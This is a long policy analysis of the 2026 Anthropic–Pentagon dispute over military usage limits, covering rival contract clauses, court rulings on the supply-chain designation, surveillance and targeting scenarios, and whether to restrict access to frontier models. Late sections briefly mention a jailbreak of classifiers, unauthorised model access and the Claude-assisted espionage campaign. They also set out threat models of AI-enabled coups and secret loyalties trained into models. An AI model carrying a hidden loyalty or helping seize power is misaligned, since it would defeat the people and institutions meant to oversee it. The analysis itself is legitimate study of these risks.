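The Pentagon had made this demand before the memorandum. In fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, it told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

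In a public statement on February 26, Amodei described the scope of the two bans. The first covered mass domestic surveillance, but not lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, which Anthropic supported. The second covered weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. Amodei defended the surveillance ban mostly on grounds of democratic values and the weapons ban mostly on grounds of reliability. The court record also includes a technical concern about surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

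OpenAI's deal followed on February 27, hours after chief executive Sam Altman publicly backed Anthropic's stand (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*). OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and added wording on weapons and surveillance. The backlash included a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, and on March 2 OpenAI announced stronger wording on surveillance. Altman admitted that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*).

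Google's terms are known only from press reports. Tom's Hardware reports that they allow the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company still opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, replied that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on aspirational language.

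xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have all accepted similar terms, according to Fortune (2026), which names Anthropic as the only AI lab to refuse.

| Developer | Mass surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (the terms it insisted on) | Forbidden | Forbidden if no person takes part in selecting and attacking targets | Amodei's statement and court findings, but not the full draft contract |
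| OpenAI | Forbidden if intentional, including with purchased data | The model may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | Clauses that OpenAI published; the government redacted much of the contract |
| Google | Opposed in a public statement; any contract wording is reportedly not binding | Same | Google's statement and press reports |
| xAI | No specific limit made public | No specific limit made public | Press reports |
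| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon | No specific limit made public | No specific limit made public | Press reports |

In February, after an internal ethics review, Google also limited its military work by withdrawing from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. A company can turn down a project without having to monitor anyone's use of its models, but the withdrawal restricts only what Google's own engineers build. It doesn't stop the Pentagon from using Gemini in a similar project under the "any lawful" clause.

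OpenAI's stated red lines include both of Anthropic's, yet the Pentagon accepted them on the day it broke with Anthropic. Jake Laperruque, a surveillance specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, asks why in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*. Tillipman's explanation is that the two companies gave different parties the power to interpret their limits. Anthropic reportedly wanted flat prohibitions that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI tied its limits to existing laws and Pentagon policies, which the government interprets.

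### Reading OpenAI's clauses

The clauses OpenAI published begin with a broad permission to use the model "for all lawful purposes". Under the limit that comes next, the model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" if "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

The second half of that sentence removes most of the restriction in the first. The clause bars the model from directing a weapon alone only where some other rule already requires a person, and the customer writes those rules. If no such rule exists, the clause forbids nothing.

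Existing rules may require very little. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't require a person to approve each attack. *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten guest post by anonymous non-lawyers who consulted a national security law expert, notes that the US government calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary by weapon or situation. Its writers knew of no act of Congress that specifically regulates autonomous weapons.

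"Independently" also lacks a published definition. When a model at headquarters picks missile launchers for drones to attack, as in the earlier example, the Pentagon could argue that the drones' software directs the weapons and the model only supplies information. OpenAI's summary of its red line has none of these qualifications. In September its spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects a ban on using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished passage supports that broader promise.

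Similarly, the model may not take over other "high-stakes decisions" that require a human decision-maker's approval "under the same authorities", so this limit also depends on rules made elsewhere.

The February text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The digital rights group EFF asked what "unconstrained" means and who decides. An analyst monitoring a million people is arguably under some constraint if they follow an internal procedure.

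The March 2 wording is considerably better. It bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the model for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also states that the Pentagon understands this to rule out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including by buying or using commercially acquired personal information.

Critics focus on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". US agencies have long collected large amounts of Americans' data while pursuing foreign targets and called this incidental. Tillipman warns that "intentionally" may "swallow the prohibition" unless domestic surveillance is defined to cover foreseeable side effects. Limiting the prohibition to intentional surveillance also leaves out the failure that Anthropic described to the Pentagon, in which a model gathers more information about Americans than anyone asked for.

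The opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", is also ambiguous. It might only introduce the ban, or it might mean that any surveillance those laws allow is acceptable. The mention of purchased data supports the first reading, which favours OpenAI. The government already considers many such purchases lawful, so mentioning them would serve little purpose under the second reading, and courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a contract with no effect.

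### Does the contract fix today's law in place?

OpenAI claims that if the government loosens its laws or policies, the Pentagon must still use the models under the standards that applied when it signed the contract. Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security partnerships, said OpenAI intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

The published text gives little support for this. Only the reference to Directive 3000.09 is dated ("dtd 25 January 2023"), and it appears in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment. The sentence on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. The surveillance clauses cite the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but those years are part of the laws' names and don't exclude later amendments.

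In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) analyze the weapons paragraph clause by clause and conclude that "lawful" means lawful at the time the Pentagon uses the model. Parties who don't want later changes in the law to affect their contract normally include an explicit "freezing clause", found mostly in international investment agreements. The published text has none, and experts Howard and Versweyveld asked could not recall seeing one in a government purchase.

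They also rely on Supreme Court cases, which support them unevenly. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), the Court refused to enforce a railroad's 1871 promise of free passes for life to a couple, because Congress had since made such passes illegal. OpenAI worries instead that the law will become looser. If Congress allowed more surveillance, the Pentagon could still legally keep a promise to do less, so *Mottley* doesn't settle the matter.

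*United States v. Winstar* (1996) is a closer precedent. Regulators had promised healthy savings banks favourable accounting treatment if they took over failing ones, and Congress then abolished that treatment. The banks' contracts required them to comply with "all applicable statutes", which the Court took to include future ones. That undercuts OpenAI's reading of "applicable law". But the Court also held the government liable for breaking its promise to the banks. A clearly worded promise from the Pentagon might therefore entitle OpenAI to compensation if a change in the law broke it, though it would not stop the change.

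Several lawyers reached much the same conclusion about the text. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that beyond the law, the Pentagon has to follow only its own policies, which it can change whenever it wants. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with an OpenAI employee who called the additional wording "window dressing". They were judging the excerpts published before the March 2 changes, and the unpublished parts of the contract could strengthen or weaken those excerpts.

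Even a fully effective freeze of the current rules would achieve little for weapons, because the 2023 directive it would preserve already permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews and tests. A freeze matters more if the Pentagon weakens the testing rules when it revises the directive.

### First case: profiles from purchased location records

Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of location records for five million phones near the Mexican border, most of them owned by Americans. The office asks a model to work out where each owner lives, works and worships, and to give each person a risk score.

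US Special Operations Command has already made such a purchase, buying bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of those users were American, as Laperruque (2026) supposes, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans.

Under a bare "any lawful use" clause, the developer has no contractual grounds to object to a use that the Pentagon's lawyers approve. In 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for a form of electronic location tracking, which makes location records legally riskier than browsing histories, for example. But the executive branch has never publicly explained how its data purchases comply with that ruling, and no independent court has reviewed them.

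Anthropic's terms would forbid the project, since surveillance of five million people is mass surveillance by any reasonable definition. Profiling the 200 people who attend one mosque would be harder to classify. It is domestic surveillance, but Amodei's statement doesn't specify how many people make it "mass" surveillance, so someone would have to decide.

The project as described appears to violate OpenAI's March 2 terms, because the office is deliberately using purchased data to monitor Americans. If the office instead said it was looking for foreign smugglers and had to profile everyone to find them, its requests to the model might be identical, but it could call the Americans' profiles incidental. It could also use an old government argument that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data the government already has. The word "use" in OpenAI's clause is a good answer to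 that argument, though Laperruque considers the point unresolved.

OpenAI says its agreement also excludes Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA. This exclusion would matter a great deal because those agencies have the most experience with such data. Laperruque asks what would stop one of them from having another Pentagon office run the task for it.

Google's public statement is hard to apply because "without appropriate human oversight" may qualify only autonomous weaponry, or mass surveillance as well. If it covers both, the statement would allow five million profiles as long as a person supervised the work. For xAI and the others, nothing published requires more than that the project be lawful.

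### Second case: targets approved in seconds

In the second example, a model ranks 600 possible targets. An officer sees each one on a screen, with a short reason and a confidence score, and approves or rejects it. If the officer spends five seconds on each target, the review takes 50 minutes. At five minutes per target, it would take 50 hours.

An "any lawful use" clause permits this as long as the strikes comply with the law of war. That law requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and a five-second check might fall short. But this duty applies whether or not an attack uses AI, and the clause adds nothing to it.

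If an officer takes five seconds to approve each target, Anthropic's ban doesn't apply, because a person is in the loop. OpenAI's doesn't seem to apply either, because the model isn't directing weapons "independently", and the officer's approval also satisfies any rule requiring human approval. Google's wording, "appropriate human oversight", comes closest to covering the problem, since five seconds may not be appropriate, but Google reportedly has no power to enforce it.

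So the limits at the centre of the dispute would do almost nothing to prevent one of the most likely dangers, which Laperruque calls "human in loop in name only". Laperruque cites Lavender, an Israeli system that generated targets. Staff spent less than a minute reviewing each target, and one said they contributed no more than "a stamp of approval".

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" that would guarantee reviewers at least a few seconds to review a target, Axios reports. The rule would prevent the most mechanical approvals, but it would not give an officer time to compare the target with a recent photograph, which might catch an outdated record.

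A more useful contract standard could require the reviewer to consult a source that the model didn't use, and require the system to record the time spent on review and the number of rejections. An auditor who found that one officer had approved all 600 targets in under an hour would have good reason to investigate. This standard wouldn't require anyone to define autonomy first, but the Pentagon would have to let someone read the records.

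### The telephone exception

Part of the dispute concerned what would happen if the Pentagon urgently needed to do something Anthropic's terms prohibited. According to a court declaration by Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, Anthropic's leaders proposed at a meeting on December 4, 2025, requiring the Pentagon to call Anthropic "in real time" to get permission for an exception to one of the company's red lines.

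In an earlier memo, Michael had described this as Anthropic demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy, and described the call as an offer to permit exceptions.

Both descriptions are understandable. For Anthropic, an exception makes a ban less strict, because the use would otherwise be forbidden. For a commander with 90 seconds until a swarm of drones arrives, having to call a company in San Francisco is absurd. The parties could have avoided the problem by writing exceptions in advance, so that no one would have to call. For instance, a contract could allow automatic defence against incoming missiles and drones, which some US Navy systems already provide.

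Anthropic could not have detected a skipped call or blocked the use, so it could not have enforced the "veto power" that Hegseth accused it of seeking.

A rule has some effect even if nobody can check compliance, because government lawyers read contracts and most officials will avoid an obvious breach. But it works best on people already inclined to obey it. In the location case, an office that labels its project foreign intelligence may sincerely believe it is complying. Someone outside the office would need to see the data and know the project's purpose to dispute that.

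OpenAI's classifiers and cleared staff might detect some breaches, which gives its weaker wording an advantage over Anthropic's. They also create a conflict that the published clauses don't resolve. If the safeguards block a lawful request, OpenAI could cite its "full discretion" over them, while the Pentagon could cite its right to use the models for "all lawful purposes". Altman told employees he hoped the models would be good enough for the government to put up with the safeguards "even if our safety stack annoys them". That suggests OpenAI is relying partly on the quality of its models to protect its limits.

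### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can replace the president and Congress but not the head of an AI company. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". People who like Anthropic's two limits might object to a different company's. A supplier might refuse to let its model help defend a particular ally, or might side with one party in a domestic dispute.

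Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose another contractor. He claims that a company may decline to sell its product for two purposes. Declining is very different from dictating policy when other suppliers are available, and Hegseth told Anthropic in February that there were many. The democratic objection is much stronger if one developer's model is far ahead of the rest, because a refusal could then deprive the military of something it can't get elsewhere.

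The opposing argument is that "lawful" is a poor standard when the law was written for older technology. Agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. Until recently, the work needed to read them all did much to protect the public. An analyst who spent an hour on each of the five million people in the location example would need about 2,500 working years. A model removes that obstacle without any change in the law.

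The same may be true of weapons. Astral Codex Ten points out that soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, such as an order to shoot protesters, and that leaders have to take this into account. A fully robotic force that obeyed every command would remove this check, even if no law changed.

The gaps alone don't establish that developers should fill them, and the history of surveillance supports both sides of the argument. The government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for about ten years under a provision on business records before Congress ended the programme. Elected officials can correct such abuses, but it can take them years.

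In practice, an "any lawful use" clause leaves the decision to the executive branch, whose lawyers may work in secret, rather than to elected officials as a group. Laperruque recalls Justice Department memos from 2001 that approved dragnet surveillance and torture. Officials treated them as the law for years before the government withdrew them as unsound.

Tillipman thinks these questions belong to Congress and the courts, because a contract binds only the parties that sign it. A developer that insists on strict terms may lose the work to one that doesn't. Altman told OpenAI's staff to expect at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want." A statute would apply whichever model the Pentagon chose, but in late April Congress was still far from passing one.

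## Enforcing limits when a developer and a government disagree

Until Congress legislates, a limit on military use lasts only while the developer and the government both accept it, or while one can make the other comply. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon tried most of the available ways to make each other comply, and two federal courts disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully.

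### What each side can do

A developer has the most freedom before it signs a contract, when it can decline to sell. After that, its options depend on who runs the model. A developer that hosts the model can cut off access, but one that has handed over a copy can mainly threaten to withhold new versions. That threat works slowly because the customer can keep using its copy and falls behind only as better models come out.

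A developer can also sue for breach of contract, but lawsuits are a poor way to enforce limits like Anthropic's. US courts generally award money to wronged contractors and rarely order an agency to honor a contract. If the Pentagon breached its contract by using Claude to profile a million Americans, Anthropic would struggle to show that it had lost any money, and the people profiled would not be parties to the contract. The standard disputes clause in federal purchasing also requires a contractor to keep working during a dispute, though the AI agreements may not include it.

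If one office breaks a rule, a developer may do nothing rather than end the contract, because it may not want to lose a large contract or leave troops without a tool they rely on. The contract could provide for smaller steps first, such as an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general and then a suspension of that office's access, with termination only if the breach continues.

Public criticism can make a government's demand politically costly, but a developer can't describe classified operations, and a government may retaliate.

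The government can switch suppliers like any other customer. It can also exclude a company from its supply chain, including from its contractors' work, or try to compel supply. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defence orders first. The Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic but did not, so no court has decided whether it could override a developer's usage limits. Anthropic's two bans existed only in its contracts, so the company could have lifted them without changing the model. Ordering a developer to retrain a model that refuses would be a much larger demand, closer to commissioning a new product than to getting an existing one sooner.

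### From the February meeting to the appeals court

When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a designation that excludes a supplier from certain national security procurement, or might invoke the Defense Production Act. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it in the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

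Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

Hegseth then announced on X that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred military suppliers from buying Claude subscriptions even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

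Civilian agencies began dropping Claude the same day. State Department staff received a message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury removed Claude within about a week, leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, and the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration.

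On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws. The next morning, Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of the designations that same day. Days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on March 9. One designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that challenges under this law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the other designation, made under section 3252 of the military code, in the California district court, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's post.

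On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the three actions before that court, but the injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from moving to other suppliers. On April 8, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, though it agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage military procurement during a war.

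On August 27, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then the government had conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with the company. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 act.

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

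For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and those contractors run for it, while civilian agencies may use Claude again. The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products, but outsiders cannot check this on classified networks.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the two laws. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it, while the 2018 act covers the risk that any person may do these things or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252, the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On other points, the two courts drew opposite conclusions from largely the same events.

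| Question | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover openly stated usage limits? | No, it targets covert acts | Yes, and motive is irrelevant |
| Does Anthropic's training of its models create a special risk? | No more than for any other "black box" model | Yes, enough to justify exclusion |
| Did the Pentagon have to try milder measures? | Yes, and nothing showed that it had seriously considered any | It could make "a clean break" |
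| Did Anthropic deserve a hearing first? | Yes, because nothing was urgent | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

#### What counts as manipulation

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, read "manipulate" broadly, with no bad motive required. He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Under that reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse some tasks.

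Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the statute, she read it as covering only intentional, deceptive subversion. She compared the majority's definition to manipulating a doorknob by turning it, according to Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026), which reproduces long passages from both opinions. Henderson thought Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk, although the Clearinghouse's case summary reports the opposite.

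Under the majority's broad reading, every major developer manipulates its product, because each trains its models to refuse some requests. The act still requires the risk to be "significant", but the defense secretary makes that judgment, and the majority deferred to it heavily. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary definition even though Congress's own words point to different threats.

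Henderson's reading also leaves a gap. A supplier that openly promised to shut down its model over a war it opposed would not be deceiving anyone, so the act would apparently not cover it. The Pentagon would have to deal with that supplier through ordinary purchasing rules.

#### Influence over future models

Lin dismissed Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable Claude in wartime, because Anthropic cannot access a model after delivering it. The Pentagon also decides when to adopt each new version, so it had time to give Anthropic a hearing before acting.

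Katsas replied that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It will eventually need a newer model, and Anthropic will have shaped that model's behaviour through training. This is a better argument than Michael's, because it doesn't require a secret switch. But the risk it describes grows over months or years, so it is a weak reason to skip advance notice.

#### How far to trust the government's judgment

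Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security but still looked for evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its models. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Michael. Lin found nothing in the record to explain how the company's open insistence on two limits made secret sabotage likely.

The D.C. Circuit majority saw a choice between an overly constrained model that might stop working during an operation and an unconstrained one that might invent targets for a lethal attack. Katsas wrote that the president and the defense secretary must decide how to balance those risks. On that view, the Pentagon needs a reasonable basis for its concern but does not have to show that Anthropic was planning anything.

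#### Contract term or public criticism

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas found "no causal connection" between the exclusion and Anthropic's advocacy (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). He reasoned that the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic an agreement even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and that the Pentagon acted only after the company refused the contract term.

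Lin relied on what officials had written. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo as one of the reasons its risk level had risen.

The timing does not show whether the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of the term or its criticism of it, because both came in the same public statement. Michael's memo is better evidence, and it makes it hard to accept the majority's finding that there was no connection at all. But the memo does not prove that the Pentagon would have spared a company that refused quietly. Henderson did not address the question, having already concluded that the statute did not allow the exclusion.

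### Can a military depend on a supplier that may refuse?

Whatever the statutes mean, the government has a serious practical argument. Once staff have built their work around a model, they can't replace it quickly. A supplier that objects to how they use it might withhold the next version or train that version to refuse. Commanders would then have to plan operations without knowing whether a tool they need will work, or for how long.

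The Pentagon had some reason to worry. Bot Mutiny reports, citing press accounts in the court record, that an Anthropic executive asked Palantir about the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic did not object to the use of its model and suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. But an officer who heard about the question might reasonably have wondered what Anthropic would do next time.

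The government also argued that not buying from Anthropic would not be enough, because contractors could still bring Claude into military systems. Lin noted that Michael's memo did not mention this problem and that ordinary purchasing rules appear to address risky subcontractors. The majority in Washington thought Hegseth did not have to examine each contractor's use of Claude separately.

Anthropic's best reply is that the Pentagon was always free to change suppliers. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so, and Lin agreed that it may choose any supplier. Switching would have ended the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic, whereas designating the company a security risk also punished it and warned its competitors. Henderson described the choice facing Anthropic's presumed replacement as "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

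The dependence argument also applies to suppliers that accepted "any lawful use". OpenAI accepted that term but still runs its own classifiers on its classified service, and the public version of GPT-5.2 refused almost all of the veterans' questions in FitzGerald and colleagues' test. An officer can plan around two written bans more easily than around unexpected refusals.

Lin thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the claim that Anthropic was dangerous, since the act would have treated the company as essential. The contradiction is weaker than it seems, because a military has more to fear from losing an essential tool than a minor one. The six-month phase-out also makes sense if the risk lies in future versions, since the copies already in use do not change, but much less sense if officials believed Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable Claude in wartime.

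#### The NSA's use of Mythos

The government's interest in Claude Mythos is harder to explain. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the model. Around the same time, news outlets reported that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use it and that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying it.

Lin had suspended Trump's government-wide order three weeks earlier, so NASA could use Mythos without violating it. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, where the designation under the 2018 act still applied. The D.C. Circuit had refused on April 8 to suspend that designation. If the reports are right, the NSA adopted a new Anthropic model while the Pentagon was ordering staff to remove the company's products. The NSA may have had an undisclosed exemption.

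One possible explanation is that the NSA could manage the risk by testing Mythos in isolation, using it only to look for software flaws and keeping it away from operations that would fail if the model refused. If so, the government could have used milder measures than exclusion, at least for some uses. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would collaborate on such work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

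### Preparing for the next dispute

#### Replaceable suppliers and time to change

The Pentagon can reduce its dependence on a single developer before a dispute begins. A unit that uses one model for planning could run a second model on the same tasks every few months and record where the answers or refusals differ. The unit would also have to keep its documents and software in a form that both models can use. These steps cost money, but they would make switching much quicker.

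Contracts should set a transition period in advance. For example, the customer could keep its existing version of the model for six months after a disagreement, with the usage limits still in force, and the developer would not have to supply a new version. A proven breach could shorten the period, so that a customer that broke a limit would not keep the model for the full six months.

Contractors also need clarity about what the designation covers. Before the March injunction, the Justice Department described the section 3252 designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had in his post. It told Lin's court that contractors could use Claude for other customers, and even to write software for a Pentagon national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

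After the September ruling on the 2018 act, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade group CCIA objects to the uncertainty. A cautious firm may drop a supplier even where the law doesn't require it, so a designation can do more damage than its legal terms alone would.

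#### Someone both sides accept

Anthropic and the Pentagon had nobody to settle disagreements about whether a use crossed one of the limits. A contract could name an arbiter with a security clearance, such as a retired judge, supported by technical staff. If the developer suspected a breach, the arbiter would examine the logs and the operation's purpose, then tell the developer only whether a breach had occurred. The developer could then act without learning any secrets.

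The Pentagon would probably reject an arbiter who could halt an operation. It might accept one who ruled afterwards and decided only whether the developer could suspend an office's access or end the contract. This arrangement would not help people harmed by the first breach, but it would make a second one less likely. It would also protect the Pentagon from a developer ending a contract over a rumour.

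#### What Congress could change

Congress could settle the argument over "manipulate" by amending the 2018 act so that the word does not cover restrictions a supplier openly writes into its contract. The Pentagon could still refuse to buy from that supplier, and could exclude one that hid a function or secretly altered a product. A developer that insisted on limits could lose the sale, but would not risk a public finding that it threatens national security.

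That amendment would leave open which uses to forbid. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, but such rules become law only if both chambers pass them and the president signs them, or Congress overrides a veto. Domestic surveillance would need its own rules, including rules on data that agencies buy. Congress would also have to let someone outside the Pentagon inspect classified uses, or a breach of the new law could be as hard to detect as a breach of Anthropic's contract.

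## Should the most capable models be confined to overseen users?

If Congress let someone outside the Pentagon inspect classified uses and stop unlawful ones, military analysts would be overseen users in the same sense as the security teams in Anthropic's restricted programmes. Some researchers want the most capable models to go only to users of that kind. The argument for such a rule has three premises:

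1. Some AI capabilities would let a few people do great harm.
2. Checking users' identities and recording what they do makes that harm less likely.
3. Keeping a capability from the public for a while gives defenders time to prepare.

There is good evidence for the first premise in cybersecurity. Claude did most of the tactical work in the 2025 espionage campaign, and newer models are much better at writing exploits. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner and comes mostly from developers' own judgments and exercises with small teams.

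The second premise is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect. Developers have used logs to find real attackers. But people who had never applied for Mythos Preview gained access to it on the day it was announced, and developers don't know how much misuse they miss. The third premise holds for defenders with enough staff to use the time, such as Mozilla, but much less so for volunteers who maintain open-source software.

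The argument also needs a fourth premise, that the people who keep access are, taken together, less dangerous than the people who lose it.

The evidence that logs and account bans help is a good reason to host a model instead of publishing its weights, but a weaker reason to keep a hosted model from the public. Anthropic sells Fable to anyone and passes dangerous requests to an older model, so the public gets most of what Fable can do. To justify withdrawing Fable as well, supporters of restriction would have to show that its classifiers fail often enough, on serious enough tasks, to outweigh what everyone else would lose. The June jailbreak doesn't show this if Anthropic is right that its weaker models could produce the same demonstration.

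### Power in a few hands

Restricting access leaves the strongest models with a few companies and the governments they supply. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why this could be dangerous even in an established democracy. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems could do these people's work, a president or a company's chief executive would need far fewer willing people to seize power.

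Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone who controls training could give a model a secret loyalty that its later users, including the military, know nothing about. A small group could have sole use of a model far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Restricting access makes sole use more likely and makes a secret loyalty harder to find, because fewer outsiders can test the model.

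Their safeguards include rules against helping with a coup, audits that look for secret loyalties, and openness about what models can do and how institutions use them. They also want several independent institutions to have access to powerful capabilities, so that a legislature could use the same quality of model as the executive it is supposed to check. None of these measures requires publishing the weights.

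A supporter of restriction can therefore accept most of these proposals. About 200 organisations had Mythos by June, and rival developers had strong models of their own, so nobody had the kind of exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear. The danger depends on how far one group gets ahead. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. At twice the speed, a six-month lead represents as much progress as a one-year lead did before.

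A developer's own staff use its models before any customer does, and restrictions that apply only to customers would not cover that use. Stix and colleagues warn that a company using its best models to speed up its own research could accumulate power without outsiders noticing. They recommend limiting which employees can use such models, setting up a board and a technical team to oversee internal use, and giving selected government agencies information before that use begins.

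#### Governments as trusted users

Vetting also tends to leave the most trusted users with the least outside scrutiny. Anthropic can read a power company's prompts to Mythos but not an officer's prompts to Claude Gov, even though a mistake by the officer could kill people.

Governments have their own overseers, including commanders, inspectors general, courts and legislatures. Their oversight is a reasonable safeguard where they can see the records and act on them, but a poor one where nobody outside the chain of command learns of the use. Grogan predicts a permanent split, in which a classified branch of AI develops abilities that the public cannot see or measure. This is a forecast, but more frontier models are clearly moving onto classified networks.

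Secrecy could also frighten other countries. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how a rival state might attack first if it expected the United States to gain AI powerful enough to threaten its survival, even if such AI turned out to be impossible. Patell and Guest don't think this outcome is certain, or that restraint is necessarily the best response. But confining the strongest models to one government's users would give a nervous rival more reason to fear them, because it would be less able to inspect them.

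### People and countries left out

Hours after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in finance executives to warn them about it. Banks including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup began testing the model at the officials' urging. European banks complained that they had no access, and the French developer Mistral responded by starting work on its own model.

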